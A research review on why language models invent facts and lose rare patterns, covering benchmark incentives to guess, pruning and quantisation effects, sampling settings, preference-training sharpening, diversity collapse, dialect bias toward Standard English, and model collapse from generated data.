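| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 36% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 34% | 20% |

The check greatly reduced errors. It would lower every model's place in a ranking based on accuracy, but raise it in a ranking that subtracted a point for each error.

Kalai and colleagues propose stating the penalty in the question. If a correct answer earns one point and an error costs L points, a model with probability p of being right should answer when

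p > L/(1 + L).

If an error loses three points, a model should answer only if it is more than 75% sure. When the instructions stated the penalty, the consistency check improved all four models' scores, even when that penalty was zero. With no penalty, a model used its second answer to choose the better of the two instead of abstaining.

The experiment shows that common tests reward guessing, but it doesn't show how much of models' actual guessing comes from these tests. Developers don't always choose the model that guesses more. For example, OpenAI's GPT-5-mini scores slightly lower than the older o4-mini on SimpleQA because it often abstains, but it makes far fewer errors.

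### Too little data or too little capacity

The singleton argument does not explain every invented fact. Models often make up scholarly references, yet most publications appear several times online, for example on authors' websites and in the reference lists of other papers. Kalai and Vempala therefore see no statistical reason for a model to get these references wrong, and suggest limited capacity as one possible cause. The earlier finding that larger models give more accurate references supports this.

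Enlarging a model without adding data would have a different effect under each cause. If the model lacked capacity, it should learn more of the facts in its corpus. Extra capacity would not help if the corpus lacked the facts, and the errors could then be prevented only by adding text that contains them, letting the model search, or having it abstain. More text about facts already in the corpus could help a model with too little capacity, because it raises their share of the corpus, but it would not supply the missing ones.

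Researchers can also test the effect of capacity by removing some from a trained model, since the training data stay the same. They can do this by quantisation or by pruning, which removes some of a network's weights, often those closest to zero. Neither method is equivalent to training a smaller model, which could divide its capacity differently from the start.

### What pruning and quantisation damage

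In *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?* (2019), Hooker, Courville and colleagues compared groups of image classifiers trained with and without pruning. For each test image, they checked whether the most common predicted label differed between the two groups. Average accuracy barely changed even when pruning removed a large share of the weights, but the most common label did differ for a small set of images. Many of these were atypical, unclear or wrongly labelled, and people also found them harder to classify.

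A pruned network may give a wrongly labelled image its true label, so not every disagreement was an error by the pruned network. The result still fits Feldman's theory, because memorising unusual examples takes capacity.

In *Characterising Bias in Compressed Models*, Hooker, Moorosi and colleagues (2020) studied how pruning affects different groups of people, using networks that recognised blond hair in CelebA. Pruning again had little effect on average accuracy, but it did more harm to performance on underrepresented groups. CelebA has so few blond men that a network with less capacity can make more errors on them and still keep a good average.

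Pruning a language model impairs its recall of stored facts sooner than its ability to use information in the prompt. Jin, Clement and colleagues (2023), in *The Cost of Down-Scaling Language Models*, found that recall of facts from training fell considerably once they removed more than about 30% of the weights. The models could still find answers in a supplied text after losing 60% to 70%. A heavily pruned model may therefore still work well with a search tool.

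Quantisation to about two bits per weight can also damage rare knowledge, as the earlier tests on rare words showed. Milder quantisation often does little harm. *Through a Compressed Lens* (2025) found that it usually reduced recall of facts modestly, with larger losses in smaller models, and occasionally improved recall.

Studies have found that quantization harms some languages more than others. In *How Does Quantization Affect Multilingual LLMs?* (2024), Marchisio, Dash and colleagues found that languages with non-Latin scripts were harmed most. Automatic tests also understated the damage. In Japanese, they showed an average drop of 1.7%, while human judges reported a drop of 16% on realistic prompts. Mekala, Atmakuru and colleagues (2025) tested models on long documents in *Does Quantization Affect Models' Performance on Long-Context Tasks?* Storing weights in eight bits lowered accuracy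 by only about 0.8% on average, but four-bit methods caused much larger losses on some tasks, and these losses tended to be worse in languages other than English.

These results don't isolate the effect of rarity, because languages also differ in script and in how many tokens a sentence takes. Pruning also doesn't always harm performance in languages with little data. Ahia, Kreutzer and Hooker (2021), in *The Low-Resource Double Bind*, pruned models that translated from English into Yoruba, Hausa, Igbo and German. Pruning had little effect on translation quality for sentences resembling common training examples, but reduced it for unusual ones. However, it improved translation of text very different from the training data, perhaps because the models had memorised fewer peculiarities of their small datasets.

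Whether a loss counts as disproportionate also depends on how one measures it. Suppose quantisation lowers accuracy on common facts from 90% to 85% and on rare facts from 20% to 15%. Both fall by five percentage points, so a study that reports only that drop would show no difference between them. But the model has lost about 6% of its correct answers on common facts and 25% of those on rare facts.

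## Minority views, dialects and uncommon answers in generated text

A language model can learn a minority pattern at its true frequency and still almost never write it. Log loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match the true frequencies, but developers usually then train the model with other data and objectives, and the software that chooses each token often alters the probabilities again. A pattern that disappears from the output at these later stages may still be in the model, and a different prompt or setting can sometimes restore it.

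### Temperature, top-p and greedy choice

Suppose a model assigns probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10% to three possible answers to a question. Plain sampling would produce the answers at those rates. Most systems have a temperature setting, T, which raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they add up to one. A temperature of 0.5 sharpens the probabilities by squaring them before rescaling. The squares are 0.36, 0.09 and 0.01, which add up to 0.46, so the new probabilities are about 78%, 20% and 2%.

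Top-p sampling keeps the likeliest options until their probabilities add up to p and discards the rest. Greedy choice always takes the likeliest option.

| Method | Common answer | Less common answer | Rare answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling (temperature 1) | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| Temperature 0.5 | 78% | 20% | 2% |
| Temperature 2 | 47% | 33% | 19% |
| Top-p with p = 0.9 | 67% | 33% | 0% |
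| Greedy choice | 100% | 0% | 0% |

If a model gives "whilst" its true share of 5%, a temperature of 0.5 reduces it to about 0.3%. Top-p sampling with p = 0.9 removes it, because "while" already has 95% of the probability.

Developers accept these losses because the unlikely options also include nonsense. LeBrun and colleagues found that models give garbled sentences too much probability. If 1% of the probability at each step went to tokens that ruin the text, only about 13% of 200-token responses would contain no such token. Cutting off unlikely tokens removes most of these errors, but it also removes any minority form that is equally improbable.

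Sharpening favours the most likely wording, which may not express the most common view. Suppose the 60% view is expressed in ten wordings, each with a probability of 6%, while the 30% and 10% views have one wording each. Squaring the probabilities of whole answers and rescaling them to sum to 100% reduces the 60% view to 26% and raises the 30% view to 66%. In practice, temperature is applied token by token, so the result also depends on where the wordings diverge.

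### How preference training changes the shares

Preference training teaches a model to write responses that people like. Raters score or compare responses, and a separate reward model learns to predict their judgements. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the language model to get higher rewards. Without another constraint, the language model could maximize its reward by always giving the highest-scoring response, which *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* calls distribution collapse. Developers therefore often add a penalty for moving away from the model's original probabilities.

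If B(y) is the original model's probability for response y, π(y) is the new one and r(y) is the reward, training maximises

E[r(y)] − β KL(π‖B),

where β sets the strength of the penalty. With natural logarithms, this equals

−β E[ln(π(y) / (B(y) e^(r(y)/β)))].

Dividing B(y) e^(r(y)/β) by its total over all responses, Z, turns it into a probability distribution, π*. The objective is then β ln Z − β KL(π‖π*). It is largest when the KL divergence is zero, so the best possible model is

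π*(y) = B(y) e^(r(y)/β) / Z.

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) show in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* that if two responses have equal rewards, the ratio of their probabilities stays the same however weak the penalty is. If raters had no preference between the two words, "whilst" would keep its 5%. But a difference in reward multiplies the ratio by e^(difference/β), where β is the weight of the penalty. A difference of 0.1 multiplies it by 2.7 when β is 0.1, and by more than 10^43 when β is 0.001, a value that GX-Chen and colleagues describe as commonly used.

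Raters may cause such differences by liking familiar text. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, call this typicality bias and write the reward as

r(y) = u(y) + α ln B(y),

where u(y) is the response's real quality and α is the strength of the bias. They use the original model's probability as a measure of familiarity, because that model learned from a huge amount of text. Substituting this reward into the formula for π* gives

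π*(y) ∝ B(y)^(1 + α/β) e^(u(y)/β).

Among equally good responses, preference training therefore raises the original probabilities to the power 1 + α/β. If α equals β, the power is 2, and answers with probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10% move to 78%, 20% and 2%, as they would if the original model were sampled at a temperature of 0.5. Sampling the trained model at a temperature of 1 doesn't undo this, because the sharpening is in its weights.

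To test for the bias, Zhang and colleagues took 6,874 pairs of responses from HelpSteer, a collection of human ratings. The responses in each pair answered the same prompt and had the same correctness score. Raters tended to find the more probable response more helpful. The estimate of α was 0.57 ± 0.07 with one base model as the measure of familiarity and 0.65 ± 0.07 with another.

These estimates are good evidence that raters reward probable text, but the effect may not all be bias. A clear response may be both more probable and more helpful than a muddled one that is equally correct. Zhang and colleagues used the average log probability per token, while the formula uses the log probability of the whole response, so the estimates don't show how much preference training sharpened any particular model.

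The formula for π* also assumes that the model can reach the ideal distribution. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) considers what happens when it can't. Suppose one achievable model gives many different answers, 97% of them valid, and another repeats a single answer that is valid 99% of the time. If the penalty is weak enough, training favours the second model, even if the ideal distribution is both varied and completely valid.

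### Which stage of training reduces variety

Before preference training, developers usually fine-tune a base model on example responses. This stage uses log loss, so the model learns how often each kind of response appears in the examples. If the examples cover a narrow range of views or dialects, the model's responses will too, even though the objective is unbiased.

Zhang and colleagues measured how much a model's continuations of the same poem differed from each other, on a scale where 100% is the most varied. The base version of a 70-billion-parameter model scored 45.4%. The score fell to 20.8% after fine-tuning on examples and to 10.8% after preference training. About 70% of the loss happened before preference training, so raters' liking for familiar text can't be the main cause in this model, unless it also influenced the choice of examples.

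*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) tested three versions of Olmo 3, an open 7-billion-parameter model, on 15 tasks. The researchers generated 16 responses to each prompt and measured how much the responses differed in meaning. The Think version learned from about 2.3 million worked examples written by two other models. The Instruct version started from the fine-tuned Think model and learned from a wider range of sources. The RL-Zero versions skipped both fine-tuning on examples and preference training. The table gives changes as a percentage of the base model's variety.

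| Version | Fine-tuning on examples | Preference training | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93% |

The broader examples restored some of the variety that the Think model had lost, which suggests that the choice of examples affects variety. Preference training then removed much of the restored variety. The Think model did especially badly on PRISM, a set of conversations about contested values, where it lost 78% of the base model's variety.

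Some of the lost variety consisted of mistakes. When Karouzos and colleagues compared only correct responses, 38% of the loss remained on a programming test and 83% on a test of following instructions. In creative writing, the Think and Instruct models lost 63% of the base model's variety, yet an AI judge preferred their stories to the base model's more than 97% of the time. Their stories became more alike despite using a more varied vocabulary. RL-Zero models kept almost all of the variety but won only about half of the comparisons.

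*The Price of Format* (Yun, An and colleagues, 2025) found that the prompt formats conventionally used with tuned models may also suppress variety.

### Asking for several answers at once

Zhang and colleagues propose a remedy that needs no training. The user asks for five jokes with their probabilities instead of one joke. If a tuned model gives the most typical response to every request, it should answer this one with a varied list, because that is the typical response to such a request.

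On the poems, this method kept the preference-trained model's variety at about 30%. That was 66.8% of the base model's variety, compared with 23.8% for ordinary prompts. Across several models and kinds of creative writing, the method raised variety 1.6 to 2.1 times. When Zhang and colleagues asked Claude 4 Sonnet for US states with probabilities, the averaged probabilities were close to each state's frequency in a large web corpus. Ordinary prompts mostly produced California and Texas.

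Much of the benefit may come from asking for several answers rather than from asking for probabilities. When people rated the variety of jokes from 1 to 4, ordinary prompts scored 1.83, a request for five jokes scored 2.93, and one that also asked for probabilities scored 3.01. Asking for probabilities made a larger difference for poems and stories. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) tested simple questions with many correct answers and found no consistent benefit from asking for probabilities. With up to 100 answers allowed, GPT-4o covered 93% of the correct ones when asked for all of them and 87% when also asked for probabilities, while a small Llama model did slightly better with probabilities.

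### Similar answers from different models

People often ask several models the same question to get a wider range of ideas. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) studied how much this helps. They collected about 26,000 open-ended requests from real conversations with a chatbot and gave 100 of them to more than 70 models, drawing 50 responses per request from each model. They analysed 25 of the models in detail. They used another model to convert each response to a vector, and measured the similarity of two responses as the cosine of the angle between their vectors.

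When the same model answered the same request repeatedly, the average similarity between its responses was above 0.8 in 79% of cases. The average similarity between responses from different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Two Qwen models wrote identical mottos for a social media page. Jiang and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 1 with top-p at 0.9, so part of the repetition may come from discarding the least likely tokens at each step.

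Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, questioned what these figures mean. Responses to the same request share a subject and a format, so they are more alike than responses to unrelated requests, which have a similarity of about 0.1. Using the original responses from 43 of the models, Schaeffer and colleagues found that even pairs expressing different ideas had a typical similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and that 20% to 32% of them exceeded 0.8. Pairs in the original study exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so the models did repeat themselves, though less than the raw figures suggest.

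In the best-known example, the models wrote a metaphor involving time. Jiang and colleagues described two main groups of responses, one comparing time to a river and the other to a weaver. Schaeffer and colleagues found a river in 90.2% of the responses and weaving in 3.3%, along with many other rare comparisons. When they asked newer models to write as a poet known for startling images, or to avoid the obvious metaphor, the share of classifiable responses that used the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35%, but the number of different ideas did not increase significantly.

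Neither study compared the models with people. The river is a very old metaphor, and if 90% of human writers used it, a perfect compressor would use it 90% of the time. Two models that had learned the same corpus perfectly would give the same range of answers, so similarity between models doesn't by itself show that they have lost anything.

Yang, Wenger and So (2026), in *Where Models Converge and Humans Diverge*, counted how many human responses had at least one similar response in a sample from a model, then repeated the count with an equally large sample from other people. They tested five open models tuned to follow instructions, using two standard creativity tests and Harry Potter fan fiction.

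| Source of the sample | Uses for an object | Unrelated words | Fan fiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models at temperature 0.3 | 21% | 22% | 40% |
| Models at temperature 1 | 50% | 55% | 53% |
| Other people | 89% | 89% | 89% |

The low temperature explains part of the shortfall, but a large gap remains at a temperature of 1. The models fell furthest behind on unusual responses. The fan fiction they missed was more likely to have characters from outside the Harry Potter books or to be written in fragments. Larger models did no better, and pooled responses from all five models still covered less than one human sample did. Since Yang, Wenger and So tested only tuned models, they can't tell whether pretraining or later training caused the remaining gap.

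### Distributions of opinion

Survey questions make losses easier to measure, because pollsters know what share of people gave each answer. *SimBench* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) combined 20 sets of survey and experimental data and tested how well 45 models predicted those shares. A score of 100 means a perfect match, and zero means no better than giving every answer the same probability. The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 40.8, and most models scored below 20.

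Tuning improved predictions on questions where people mostly agreed and worsened them where people were divided, as sharpening would. Squaring shares of 95% and 5% and rescaling them to sum to 100% moves about 5 percentage points to the most common answer, while doing the same to shares of 50%, 30% and 20% moves about 16.

Overall, the tuned models above 10 billion parameters did better than their base versions, while smaller ones often did worse. But Hu and colleagues read the base models' probabilities for each answer directly and asked the tuned models to state percentages. The tuned models did much worse when judged by their answer probabilities, so part of their lead comes from this difference in method.

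*Speak vs. Know* (2026) describes how the probabilities a model assigns to answers tend to concentrate on one or two options, while the percentages it states are closer to those of real people. *BehaviorBench* (2026) likewise found that models usually described a population more accurately than they imitated it through repeated answers. A model that can state that 10% of people hold a view has not lost that information, even if it never expresses the view when asked for an opinion, so limited capacity is an unlikely cause of the omission.

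Jo (2026), in *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*, tried to correct the probabilities that a tuned Llama model with a billion parameters gave to answers on US survey questions. The average distance between the model's distribution and the public's was 0.22. The best single temperature reduced it to 0.17. Temperature cannot change the order of the answers, so it can't correct the ranking where the model puts a minority answer above the majority one. Fine-tuning the model on the survey shares with log loss reduced the distance on new questions to 0.13. This suggests that the errors came from wrong rankings as well as excessive sharpness, at least in a model this small.

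*Spectrum Tuning* (2025) found that tuned Gemma and Qwen models were worse calibrated than their base versions in all ten comparisons. It proposes further training on a wide range of distributions, which produced the best calibration in nine of 15 cases.

Even a perfectly calibrated model reproduces each group's share of its corpus, which may differ from the group's share of the population. If a group makes up 10% of a country but writes 2% of its web text, a perfect compressor gives the group's writing a 2% share. *AlignSurvey* (2025) notes that models often reflect the preferences of well-educated people who are active online, and found that general-purpose models were particularly bad at reproducing the answers of under-represented groups. Claims that a model is representative also need care because, as *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) points out, many rest on tests with a narrow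 range of people.

### Under-representation, stereotypes and refusals

A group's views can be missing from generated text in several ways. Suppose a group makes up 10% of the population, and 60% of its members support a policy while 40% oppose it. If only 2% of a model's answers reflect the group's views, the group is under-represented. If the model's answers always support the policy when it is asked to answer as a member, they flatten the group by leaving out the 40% who oppose it. The answers stereotype the group if they give reasons that outsiders attribute to its members but few members hold.

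*Large language models that replace human participants* (2024) argues that models are likely to misportray demographic groups and understate the variety within them. Its experiments with four models and 3,200 participants from 16 demographic identities support both claims. It also warns that naming an identity in the prompt can imply that the identity defines the person.

Raising the temperature can make a flattened portrayal of a group more varied, but it doesn't correct a stereotype. If a corpus contains more text about a group by outsiders than by its members, a model can match the corpus and still misrepresent the group. Correcting that requires text from the members themselves, or training that teaches the model whose voice to use.

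Refusals have a different cause, because developers deliberately train models to decline some requests. If a model declines 80% of requests to argue for one view and 10% of requests to argue for the opposite one, users who ask for the first view will get it far less often, however well the model can express it. A study that compared only the completed answers would miss this difference.

### Dialects

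A dialect form can be rare in the corpus and still be the most likely choice for a particular writer. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) tested whether models adapt to such a writer. The study used 17,479 tweets in African American English (AAE), a dialect that over 30 million people speak, each paired with a machine translation into Standard American English. The researchers gave six tuned models the beginning of a tweet and compared two continuations. After "But I ain't doing no dishes", for example, one continuation began with "Imma" and the other with "I'm going to".

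The standard continuation was more predictable for all six models, even after a beginning in AAE. The difference was largest for sentences with grammatical features such as the double negative in "ain't nobody". When asked to choose between the continuations, most models also picked the standard one more often. Gemma 3 chose the AAE continuation after an AAE beginning 63% of the time, but only 43% of the time on a separate test set.

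These comparisons don't show how far the models underestimate AAE as a whole. AAE speakers spell many words in several ways and often mix AAE with standard forms, so even a perfectly calibrated model could give one standard wording a higher probability than any single AAE wording. In that case, a system that always picks the most likely text would still change the writer's AAE to the standard wording.

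The researchers then added a vector pointing from standard English towards AAE to the models' internal representations. After AAE text, the models then chose AAE 18 to 24 percentage points more often, and in most cases their standard English changed little. Three native speakers judged the new text a better match for the dialect in 73% of comparisons and the original text better in 10%. The models had therefore learned a good deal of AAE that they didn't normally use. The study did not include base models, so it can't show how much of the preference for standard English came from tuning. It does cite earlier work that found the same preference in reward models.

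Dialect also affects how accurately models answer questions. *Analyzing Dialectical Biases in LLMs for Knowledge and Reasoning Benchmarks* (2025) took questions that models had answered correctly in standard English and rewrote them in other dialects. On MMLU, accuracy fell by 7 to 20 percentage points for African American and Singaporean English.

### Training on generated text

Generated text ends up on the web, where developers collect it to train new models. Shumailov and colleagues showed in 2024 that repeating this process causes model collapse, in which the tails of the original distribution disappear (recounted in *Anchored or Drifting*, 2026).

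Chance alone can produce this result. Suppose that each new model learns the share of "whilst" from 50 choices by the previous model, and that the first model has the right share of 5%. There is an 8% chance that none of the 50 choices is "whilst". The next model then gives the word a probability of zero, and no later model can recover it. The share can also rise by chance, so if the process continues long enough, "whilst" disappears in about 95% of cases and replaces "while" in the other 5%. The average share across all cases stays at 5%, but each case ends with only one of the two words in use. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) describes the same effect for a bell curve, whose width shrinks to zero.

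Larger samples slow this process, but sharpening speeds it up. If every generation samples at a temperature of 0.5, the share of "whilst" falls from 5% to 0.28% and then to 0.0008%, even with unlimited data. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) also found that biased estimation speeds up collapse.

Other researchers replied that developers don't throw away their old data. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) reports that collapse does not occur when each model trains on the original data together with all the text generated so far. But too much generated text still makes the final model worse than one trained only on real data. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) also stresses that training needs a high enough share of real data. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* cites a proof that collapse can persist even when real and generated data are mixed.

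These findings conflict less than they seem to, because real text can keep a rare pattern from disappearing without restoring its true share. If half of each training set is real text and the other half comes from the previous model at a temperature of 0.5, the share of "whilst" settles at about 2.5%. With only 10% real text, it settles at about 0.5%.

### Whether output should match the population

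Whether any of these changes is a fault depends on what the text is for. Researchers who study pluralism in AI distinguish between representing views in proportion to how common they are in a population, presenting the whole range of reasonable views, and adopting a particular view on request.

Matching the population suits a simulated survey, where a model that gave the majority answer every time would be useless. It works less well for advice. If 30% of people believe a falsehood about a medicine, a model that matched the population would give that falsehood to 30% of its users. Each user would also see only one answer, so most would remain unaware of the alternatives even if the answers across all users matched the population exactly. Someone also has to choose which population to match, and the share of people who hold a view can differ greatly between the world, a single country and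 the readers of a specialist journal.

Making alternative answers equally likely keeps a popular view from crowding out a minority one. GX-Chen and colleagues propose training for this by replacing the reward of every response y above a quality threshold with r(z) + β ln(B(z)/B(y)), where B is the probability under the original model and z is the good response with the highest B. All good responses then share the base reward r(z), and the second term exactly offsets the original model's preference among them, so they become equally likely. By this standard, even a model that uses "whilst" at its correct rate of 5% has too little variety.

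On questions of opinion, someone must first decide which views deserve equal room. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) trains a model to present several defensible views within the range that society accepts at the time. That range can exclude a minority view that later turns out to be right. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) proposes measuring both coverage, the share of people's views that a response includes, and validity, the share of the response's views that people hold or consider defensible. If people hold five views and a response gives three of them plus one that nobody holds or considers defensible, its coverage is 60% and its validity is 75%. A model could reach full coverage by listing every view it can generate, but this would lower its validity.

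When evidence can settle a question, the best-supported answer is the best one to give, however few people believe it. Sharpening is a poor way to find that answer because it favours whatever the model already gives the highest probability. In Krestnikov's experiments, that was usually the false answer when most of the data contained the same mistake. Matters of taste may have no best-supported answer, and giving everyone the most popular answer reduces the variety of what people read without making any response more accurate.

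The standard for dialect is different, because the model should follow the writer's own usage unless the writer wants something else. A model that uses "whilst" 5% of the time suits neither a writer who always uses it nor one who never does. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* cites research in which Black users found unwanted corrections hurtful and wanted to choose when a model used AAE.
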